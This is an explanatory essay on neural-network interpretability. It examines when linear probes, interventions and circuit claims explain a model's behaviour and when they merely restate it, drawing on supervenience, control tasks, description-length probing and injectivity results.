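# Explanation versus restatement in probing and circuit analysis of neural networks

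## Probes, circuits and why behaviour always depends on activations

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn an input into an output. Nobody knows in advance what those weights will compute, so researchers measure what happens inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this practice back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over many units. In the current form of this work, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the internal mechanisms behind particular behaviours. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety, because a network could behave well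 in tests and badly elsewhere.

A network's internal state determines its output, so for every behaviour of every network, there is some way of reading the state that recovers the behaviour. Researchers who find such a reading often report it as an explanation, for example that the model refused a request because a particular pattern was active. They may have learned how the network works, or they may only have described its behaviour again in internal terms.

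### What researchers measure

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The most studied activations form the residual stream, which has one vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) at each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads carry information from one position's vector to another's, while feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. After the last layer, a readout turns the vector at the last position into next-token probabilities.

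A probe is a small model that a researcher trains afterwards to predict some chosen property from the activations. The commonest kind is linear:

p̂ = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, W is a matrix with one row for each value the property can take, and b is a list of offsets. The product W·h + b gives each value a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The researcher keeps the network's weights frozen, fits only W and b on inputs with known labels, and then tests the probe on new inputs. If the probe predicts their labels well, the property is decodable.

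Barez and colleagues describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Very often they could, but it is less clear what this shows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical review, points out that networks with random weights already make broad families of input properties linearly readable, so a probe can succeed on a property that the trained computation never uses.

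To test whether a network uses the information in an activation, researchers intervene by changing the activation during a run, then observe what happens to the output. *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024) sets out James Woodward's definition of an intervention. To test whether C causes E, a manipulation must change C, affect E only through C, and be independent of any other causes of E. These conditions are hard to meet in medicine but fairly easy to meet in software, where a researcher can overwrite one number without changing anything upstream of it.

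The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who found single neurons that detect French text in Pythia, a family of open language models. Ablating one raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. By these figures, the smaller model depends on its French neuron about forty times as much as the larger model depends on its own, a difference that probe accuracy would not have revealed.

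A researcher who identifies a circuit makes a larger claim of the same causal sort, namely that a subset of the network's components and connections carries out a particular behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, defines a circuit as a causal subgraph of the internal computation. Induction heads, a well-known example, are attention heads that find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the same continuation.

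### Why the output cannot vary on its own

Philosophers call the relation between activations and output supervenience. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. Her copy is worth less than the original and has a different author, so price and authorship do not supervene on the arrangement of molecules. The shapes and colours on the canvas do, because she could not have changed them without moving some molecules.

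In a network with fixed weights, the next-token probabilities supervene on the full activations of any layer, meaning that the probabilities can't differ unless the activations do. Suppose H is the set of residual-stream vectors at all token positions just after some layer, and p is the output distribution. The later layers compute p from only H and the weights, so p = g(H), where g is the rest of the network. Two inputs that produce the same H therefore produce the same p.

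The proof requires the computation to be deterministic and every path from the input to the output to run through H. It does not depend on training, so p supervenes on H just as strictly in a network with random weights, even though the output is gibberish. The only exception is the result of a random draw, such as a next token that the software samples from p. The distribution p still supervenes on H, and so does any property that depends only on p, such as the probability that a reply opens with a refusal.

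Work on brains shows how much this weakens a successful decoding result. In *Are mental properties supervenient on brain properties?*, Vogelstein, Vogelstein and Priebe (2009) showed that a mental property supervenes on a brain property, in a suitable probabilistic sense, if and only if a perfect decoder exists, meaning that the best possible classifier of the mental property from the brain property has an error rate of zero. They call supervenience an "extremely restrictive assumption" for brains and prove that no amount of data could establish it exactly. Data can support the weaker claim that the best error rate lies below a chosen threshold. In a simulation based on the 279 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, a few hundred samples were enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the error rate was below 10%.

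An artificial network's architecture guarantees that its behaviour depends on its activations, whereas a neuroscientist would need evidence to conclude the same about a brain. The mere existence of a decoder from a network's activations to its behaviour is therefore not a discovery.

However, the guarantee is only that some decoder exists, and that decoder could be as complicated as g, which is all the remaining layers together. It does not guarantee that a *linear* probe halfway through the network will work. When one does, the researcher learns something about the format of the information, but how much that is worth is disputed. A failed probe is hard to interpret too. Vogelstein and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of samples suffices for every case, so the failure may only mean that there was too little data.

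### A probe that is always right

Every transformer's final readout is a probe that predicts the model's next-token distribution perfectly. In most designs, the readout rescales the last vector h to a standard size and then applies the formula for a linear probe, multiplying the result by a matrix U with one row per token in the vocabulary and applying softmax.

A toy network, ignoring the rescaling, has three tokens in its vocabulary and uses vectors of two numbers. The rows of U are (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "London" and (0, 1) for "the". The prompt asks for the capital of France, and the final vector is h = (2, 1). The scores are then 3 for "Paris", 2 for "London" and 1 for "the", which softmax turns into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A researcher might say that the network answered "Paris" because its final vector pointed in the Paris direction. This is true, but the Paris direction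 is by definition the direction that raises the score of "Paris", so the account only restates that "Paris" scored highly. It doesn't explain how the word "France" in the prompt led to that final vector.

This empty account still passes respectable tests. It correctly predicts the network's output on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. It also correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Overwriting h with (2, −1) changes the scores to 1, 2 and −1, so the readout "probe" predicts a switch to "London", and the network's output does switch.

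A single vector from the middle of the network, by contrast, need not determine the answer. When a real model processes the prompt "The capital of France is", attention heads in the later layers can still bring in information from other positions, including that of "France". Two runs could therefore have the same vector at the final word, "is", after half the layers and still produce different answers. If a researcher inserted the vector from the France prompt at the same place in a run on "The capital of Japan is" and the network output "Paris", that would be a finding, because the architecture doesn't guarantee this result. It would mean that by the middle layer the network had already gathered at this one position what it needs for the answer.

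The test has to be an intervention. Two vectors of several thousand numbers are almost never identical, so for any finite list of prompts, a lookup table from mid-layer vector to answer will almost always exist, whether or not the later layers also use other positions.

### Covariation and the reason for it

Philosophers had a similar disappointment with supervenience. After Donald Davidson brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1970, it seemed for a while to be a precise account of how the mental depends on the physical. Jaegwon Kim and others then argued that it only states a pattern of covariation and doesn't explain why the pattern holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, a shorter encyclopedia article, quotes Simon Blackburn, who finds supervenience by itself usually rather dull: "What is interesting is the reason why it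 holds."

Supervenience can hold trivially. Nothing can be both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo, so no two things differ in that respect, and the property vacuously supervenes on being dusty. Similarly, if a model refuses every prompt in a test set, then within that set its refusal supervenes on the activation of any neuron. Supervenience can also hold in both directions, as it does between a circle's area and its radius, and then it doesn't show which depends on which.

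Philosophers call a supervenience relation "superdupervenience" when there is an explanation of why it holds. William Lycan coined the word, and Terence Horgan used it in the title of a 1993 paper that made the demand for such explanations explicit. For instance, the electrical conductivity of metals supervenes on their thermal conductivity, and a law of physics explains why. A neural network's output likewise supervenes on its activations because the later layers compute the output from them. But this explanation is the same for every behaviour of every network, so it does not help explain why a particular network answers "Paris" to a particular question.

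Explaining behaviour requires what philosophers of science call a mechanistic model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction between mechanistic and merely descriptive models from David Kaplan and Carl Craver. A merely descriptive model may fit the data well, but it does not aim to capture the system's causal structure. A mechanistic model identifies parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon, and so also indicates how one could change it.

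Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, illustrate the difference with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as the important part of the image describes the error correctly, but it does not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook argue that this finding makes the mistake easy to explain and lets one predict what CLIP will do with other labelled objects.

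This contrast differs from the one between studying a network's insides and studying its behaviour. Williams and colleagues object to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals, since careful study of behaviour is one of the ways scientists find mechanisms. A result about a network's insides can also be purely descriptive. *Mechanistic?* (2024), which examines how researchers use the word, notes that its narrow technical sense excludes work that only correlates activations with inputs and outputs. By that standard, a probe without an intervention is descriptive.

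*Non-trivial* supervenience, as Gebharter and Sekatskaya use the term, is too weak to express all this. They apply it to cases where the mental supervenes on the physical without being identical to it. Next-token probabilities likewise supervene on the final vector without being identical to it, so the empty account of "Paris" would qualify.

Interpretability researchers do not seem to have adopted the phrase in any sense. The closest work is in neighbouring fields. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) builds a hierarchy of supervenience for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, which is a different question. *Greater than the parts* (2021), on the theory of causal emergence, comes closer. It counts a feature as emergent only if the feature supervenes on a system and also helps to predict the system's future in a way that no small group of the system's parts can match.

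### Five marks of a non-trivial claim

The following working definition is this reference's own and not a standard one in the field. A claim that some behaviour or property depends on a network's activations is non-trivial to the extent that it has these five marks:

1. It concerns less than the whole state. It picks out a part, such as one position in a middle layer or a handful of attention heads, which the architecture does not already guarantee to be enough.
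2. It fails in a null model, meaning a comparison system that lacks the claimed mechanism. The usual choice is the same network with random weights.
3. Its target has a specification independent of the output. "This direction encodes whether the text is in French" meets the condition, because people can label French text without consulting the network. "This direction encodes the tendency to answer 'Paris'" does not.
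4. It supports predictions under intervention: change this part in this way, and the output will change in that way.
5. It holds on new inputs, preferably of a kind that played no part in finding it.

The final readout succeeds under intervention and on fresh data, but it has none of the other marks of an explanation. The vector it reads contains everything in the state that can still affect the next token, the readout works equally well in a random network, and the output itself defines its target. Success on these two tests, though impressive in most sciences, therefore cannot by itself show that a finding explains the behaviour rather than restating it.

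The claims about French neurons are better supported because each concerns a single neuron, human labels define what it should detect, and ablating it had a measurable effect, though a very small one in the larger model. A separate experiment could test whether an untrained network of the same size contains a neuron that identifies French nearly as well. If it doesn't, the evidence for the claim is stronger.

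The first mark and the last two also appear in *From Approximation to Emergence*, which requires a mechanistic explanation to be localised, compositional (built from parts that combine), predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. The null model and the independent target are additions, and they are the two that the readout fails. The behaviour can still be the thing explained, as it often is, so requiring an independent target is less strict than it may seem. The internal pattern only needs some description besides "what leads to this behaviour". For a refusal, "the request mentions a weapon" would do.

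A claim without these features may still be useful. For example, a probe that detects an upcoming refusal a few layers early could work well as an alarm.

### Restatement and re-encoding

A restatement is a claim that describes a network's behaviour again in internal terms and implies nothing new that anyone could test. An example is "The network answered 'Paris' because its final vector pointed in the Paris direction." A re-encoding translates the network's internal state into new coordinates, features or words while keeping its content. People confuse the two because a translation into more familiar terms can feel like an explanation.

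The toy network shows how this happens. Replace its two activations h₁ and h₂ by their sum, s = h₁ + h₂, and their difference, d = h₁ − h₂. The vector (2, 1) becomes s = 3, d = 1. Nothing is lost, since anyone can recover h₁ and h₂ from s and d. But s now equals the score of "Paris" exactly, and it is tempting to call it the Paris feature and report that the network has one. All that has happened is a change of coordinates. (How much freedom to allow in such changes is a question that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect with an older philosophical one about which mappings may count when one says that a physical system computes something.)

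The new feature also adds no new cause. Gebharter and Sekatskaya require the variables in a causal claim to be ones that interventions can set in any combination. No one can change s while holding both h₁ and h₂ fixed, so s and the activations are not separate causes of the answer. A researcher who "turns up the Paris feature" has changed h₁, h₂ or both. The same applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a trained model that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This rewriting is approximate, so it counts as a re-encoding only as far as the reconstruction is accurate.

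Re-encodings can still be useful, because good coordinates can make it possible to state a testable claim. Suppose a researcher measured a feature like s several layers before the output and found that it rose whenever the prompt was about France, even when the prompt described the country without naming it. Suppose also that lowering the feature impaired the network's answers about French rivers and presidents as well as the capital. The feature's definition would imply none of these results, and each could have turned out false.

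## The view that a controlled probe shows what a model represents

Suppose a linear probe can detect from a middle layer's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. One reason to take this result seriously is that a transformer's layers read the residual stream in much the same way as the probe. Every attention head and feed-forward block rescales the vector, then multiplies it by a weight matrix. Each row of that matrix computes a weighted sum of the activations, as does each row of a linear probe. So if the probe can detect "plural", a single row of weights in the next layer could detect it too, rescaling aside.

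The result is also informative because the probe could have failed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a layer that stores two rarely active features in a single number. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers nearly all the variation in both, while every linear decoder misses at least half of it. So a linear probe can fail to recover a property even when it is present in the layer.

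Real networks show such differences between layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. One task was to name the relation between two marked words, for instance that herbs are the instrument a shaman uses to cure someone. A probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, was right 55.8% of the time. A probe on the next layer, which also uses the rest of the sentence, was right 75.2% of the time. When Voita and Titov gave the layers above the lowest one random weights, accuracy on that second layer was 69.1%. By these numbers, mixing in the context accounts for about two thirds of the improvement and training for the rest.

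On this view, training the model made the relation easier to read from the layer, and the layer represents the relation in that sense. But a probe is also a trained model, and a powerful one might have learned to compute the relation itself.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the search for linguistic properties in activations may not be a well-founded enterprise at all. Their argument treats a probe as a way of estimating mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let S be a sentence, T a label such as a word's part of speech, and R = f(S) the activations that the network computes from the sentence. Then

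I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on S can increase what it reveals about T, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)). Now suppose that the network never gives two sentences the same activations. Then f has an inverse, f⁻¹, which turns the activations back into the sentence. This is also a computation, so the inequality applies to it as well:

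I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. Suppose "love" is a noun in half the sentences of a corpus and a verb in the other half, and the sentence always determines which. The sentence then contains one bit of information about the part of speech. Every layer that gives different sentences different representations also contains exactly one bit, whether or not the network is trained.

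Pimentel and colleagues also drew a practical conclusion that went against common advice. Any probe q leaves at least as much uncertainty as the best possible one, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average prediction error in bits. The more accurate the probe, the closer this lower bound comes to the true value. Someone who wants to know how much information is present should therefore use the best probe available, however complicated. They saw no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure in the activations and one that learns the task itself.

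The experiments compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They trained deep probes on both and subtracted the uncertainty that remained with BERT from the uncertainty that remained with fastText. For English parts of speech, 0.39 bits remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits out of an initial 3.61. BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages on this task. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, it was ahead in all eleven, but by no more than about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

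In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector for a word in context also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative estimate to limited training data. Perfect probes would have measured how much information a sentence adds, beyond the word alone, about the word's part of speech. That is a fact about Turkish, so measuring it would not have helped anyone learn about BERT.

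### Whether language models keep their inputs distinct

The argument works only if the network is injective, meaning that different inputs produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. The assumption is not obviously true, since some components of a transformer lose information. In many designs, for instance, the normalisation step subtracts the average from a vector's entries, so two vectors that differ by the same constant in every entry come out the same.

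Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the map from prompts to the final vector at the last position is nonetheless injective with probability one. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for a chatbot, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. Some weights give the two prompts different final vectors, which rules out the first case. Randomly initialised weights therefore fall outside the thin set with probability one, and the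 paper shows that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

The final vector is a function of the vectors at all positions in any earlier layer, so those vectors together must also identify the prompt. An engineer could still make two prompts produce the same final vector, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer of any model they tested. They recovered prompts from activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until the computed vector matched the observed one. This reproduced all 100 test prompts exactly on GPT-2 Small. The procedure needs the vectors at every position, and they left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone.

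*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only over the inputs they actually receive, and that there is generally no guarantee of recovering an arbitrary input.

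These results firmly support the premise of the information-theoretic argument for decoder-only models. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. It also follows that an unrestricted probe's success is not evidence of what the network has learned. The theorem holds at initialisation as well as after training, so "this layer contains information about the part of speech" is true of every layer, even in an untrained network used as a null model.

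Mutual information is still an odd way to measure a layer's contents, because it counts any difference between two vectors, however small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts in the collision test had vectors only 0.001 apart. That difference is enough for injectivity, but the next layer may not be able to use it.

### Information that a limited readout can use

Pimentel and colleagues noted another interpretation of probing, that BERT makes syntactic information easier to extract. They thought researchers should pursue this idea, but knew of no attempt to make "ease of extraction" precise, with the possible exception of *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). That paper redefined information relative to what a limited observer can compute.

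Xu and colleagues first fix a class V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about Y given X is then the smallest average error that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing, written ∅:

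I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

This is ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, but when V is smaller, processing can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. If the encryption key is public and computing power is unlimited, the message contains everything the plain text does, but a realistic reader can use almost none of it until it is decrypted.

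An invented example shows the same thing happening inside a network. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on (x₁, x₂) can do no better than assign Y a probability of one half every time, so the linearly usable information about Y is 0 bits. Now let a layer pass on both numbers and add a third, x₃ = x₁·x₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ equals Y in all four cases, so a linear probe can get arbitrarily close to certainty, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information with Y is 1 bit both before and after the layer. The layer is injective and has added no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, but it has computed the product x₁·x₂, which a linear probe can't compute from x₁ and x₂.

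*Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the inequality, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. I think this answers the objection, as long as anyone making a claim about a layer also names V. Finding that linear readouts can recover Y from this layer but not from the one before is a discovery about what the layer does, whereas the claim that the layer contains Y is trivial.

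The choice of V still needs justification. Linear probes are a natural choice for transformers because later layers begin with linear maps. But those layers then apply nonlinear functions, so they may also be able to use a property that a linear probe misses. A linear probe's success is therefore good evidence that a property is easy for the network to use, but its failure is much weaker evidence that the property isn't.

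### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a practical check on the probe's own contribution. They noticed that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from activations that keep all the information in the input, and proposed measuring this ability directly by giving the probe a task with arbitrary answers.

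Their main experiment used ELMo and about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which linguists have labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to each occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a preposition. No network could have learned these pairings from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then trained the same kind of probe on both sets of tags and calculated

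selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones, a gap of 26.0 percentage points. For a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the gap was 4.5 points (97.3% and 92.8%). The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary ones. Its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because it scored nearly as high on tags that have nothing to do with grammar.

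| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

As the table shows, cutting the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, mostly didn't help, though it was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity.

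Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers. Linear probes were more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes exploit this because most words usually have the same part of speech. They also probed an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy there was 96.3%, close to the second layer's, but selectivity was only 20.6. One might have concluded from accuracy alone that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

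Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task doesn't resemble language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task every word always has the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore pure memorisation. They asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since people learn words by memorising them.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Taken at face value, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Results from ELMo support this doubt, since the same linear probe had different control scores on different layers. Control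 accuracy depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, so a selectivity of 26 points in one study is not comparable with 26 in another.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov wanted a measure that would separate real structure from arbitrary labels without a search for the right probe size. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens her message, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

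In the version they call the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ items in the first batch, the total length is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(batch i+1 of labels | its activations)

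where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first i batches. If a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, the later batches cost little.

The alternative, which they call the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over the weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The first term measures how far β differs from α, which gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to resolve the uncertainty that the probe leaves about the labels.

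With Hewitt and Liang's data, probes of ELMo's first contextual layer scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, and the variational code took 85 and 470. Training with the variational code also removes unneeded units from the probe. The probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

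Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech test, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained first contextual layer and 95.7% on its untrained counterpart, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. Accuracy ranked ELMo's first contextual layer above the second with one seed and below it with another, while code length gave the same order each time.

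On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags also had a longer code (302 kilobits against 173 with the online version). Voita and Titov conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. This seems to undervalue accuracy a little. The lowest layer ignores context, and so do the random tags, whereas the real tag of "love" depends on the sentence, so a probe on that layer can predict the random tags better. Description length also reflects the effort of learning the tags, which is far greater for the random ones.

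This reply is consistent with the information-theoretic argument. An injective layer can't change how uncertain the labels are given the activations, which sets the minimum number of bits needed to send them. But it can change how large a probe, or how many examples, one needs to get near that minimum, and the reply measures this difference. The result depends on the kind of probe and how Alice and Bob train it, much as usable information depends on V. Voita and Titov found the same pattern across ten settings, but all ten used probes with one or two hidden layers.

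### Probing practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these controls, sometimes almost unchanged. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang in relabelling a part-of-speech dataset with a random tag for each word.

More recent work designs controls around the shortcuts a task allows. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning. The probes predict whether a state will lead to success when researchers patch it into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the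 states at each position, which keeps the success rate at every position but breaks any link between the labels and individual states.

The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes in the main results and averaged 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. So the probes detect something besides position. Assigning random tags to words would not have tested this, because word identity was not the obvious shortcut.

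Two surveys from 2026 are cautious about what a successful probe shows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* ranks claims about a feature, from the weakest, that it is present in the activations, to the strongest, which explain the network's computation. It places the claims that a successful probe supports near the bottom. Barez and colleagues discuss control tasks alongside methods that intervene on the activations, and warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

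### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have had much the same dispute about brains. They often train a classifier to predict what a person is looking at from a brain scan. When the classifier succeeds, many people take that as strong evidence that the neural activity represents the information decoded from it. The philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and reject it, because a classifier may rely on information in the scan that the brain itself doesn't use.

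Defenders of linear classifiers in neuroscience can point out that a neuron also computes something like a weighted sum of its inputs. This resembles the argument from the transformer's weight matrices, but it is weaker for brain scans. A single measuring point in a typical scan pools the activity of a great many neurons, so the classifier's inputs are not quantities that any one neuron receives. In a transformer, the probe and the next layer have access to exactly the same numbers, so it is much safer to infer that decodable information is available to the rest of the system. It is no safer to infer that available information is used, because the next layer may have no weights that read the direction the probe found.

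### What a controlled probe establishes

A good controlled probe supports the claim that a property is accessible, meaning that readouts of a stated class, trained on a stated amount of data, can recover it from a particular layer, and that a suitable control can't account for their success. The choice of control depends on the concern. Random labels test how much the probe could have learned by itself, while a network with random weights tests whether training the network made any difference. Hewitt and Liang regard the two as complementary, and their results for the untrained network show why a researcher may want both.

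With both controls in place, the claim is more than a restatement of behaviour. It has every mark of a non-trivial claim except a prediction of what would happen under intervention.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to explain why this matters for the word "represents". On Harding's account, activations represent a property if they contain information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding imagines a version of BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. A part-of-speech probe could give this some support by reading "verb" from the activations at that word. But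 the probe would give the same reading if the model had rejected the sentence for some other reason.

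## The view that only information the model uses can explain

One way to test the suggestion about "waltzes" is to change the activations until a probe classifies the word as a noun, run the remaining layers and see whether BERT now accepts the sentence. If it doesn't, the verb reading was probably not why BERT rejected it. On the view that only information the model uses can explain its behaviour, a property in the activations explains a behaviour only if the behaviour would have been different without it.

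### Three conditions and a test for each

Harding proposes an experiment for each of the three conditions on representation: information, use and possible misrepresentation. The test for information is an ordinary probe, and the condition is met if the probe's average error on unseen inputs falls below some threshold.

Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read the property, if they read it at all. Harding therefore lets probes stand in for them. Let G be the set of successful probes that resemble what the later layers could plausibly compute, such as small linear probes. An "ablate" intervention a changes the activation vector h so that every probe in G becomes less certain:

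H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every g in G

Here H is the entropy of a probe's prediction, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A probe that assigns 90% probability to "noun" and 10% to "verb" has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the intervention changes these to 50% each, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The intervention must also preserve other properties, so probes for those properties should give nearly the same predictions before and after it.

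If the model uses a property, removing that property from its representations should make its output worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives the example of a model that must continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If removing the information that the subject is singular changes the model's probabilities from 99% for "is" and 1% for "are" to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses this information. A switch to 99% for "was" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence of use.

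To test for misrepresentation, a "correct" intervention moves the probes' predictions towards the true label, again without changing other properties. If the output improves accordingly, the original activations misrepresented the input. In the "waltzes" example, BERT should give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical once the probes read "noun". Harding includes this condition because people want to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

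These tests are ideals, because a researcher can train only a few of the probes in G and check only some of the other properties. Harding therefore treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree.

### Decodable properties that a task cannot need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained a second set on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense.

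In one of the designs, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network that could not need tense and 82.9% accurate on the other. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for the same property of the object.

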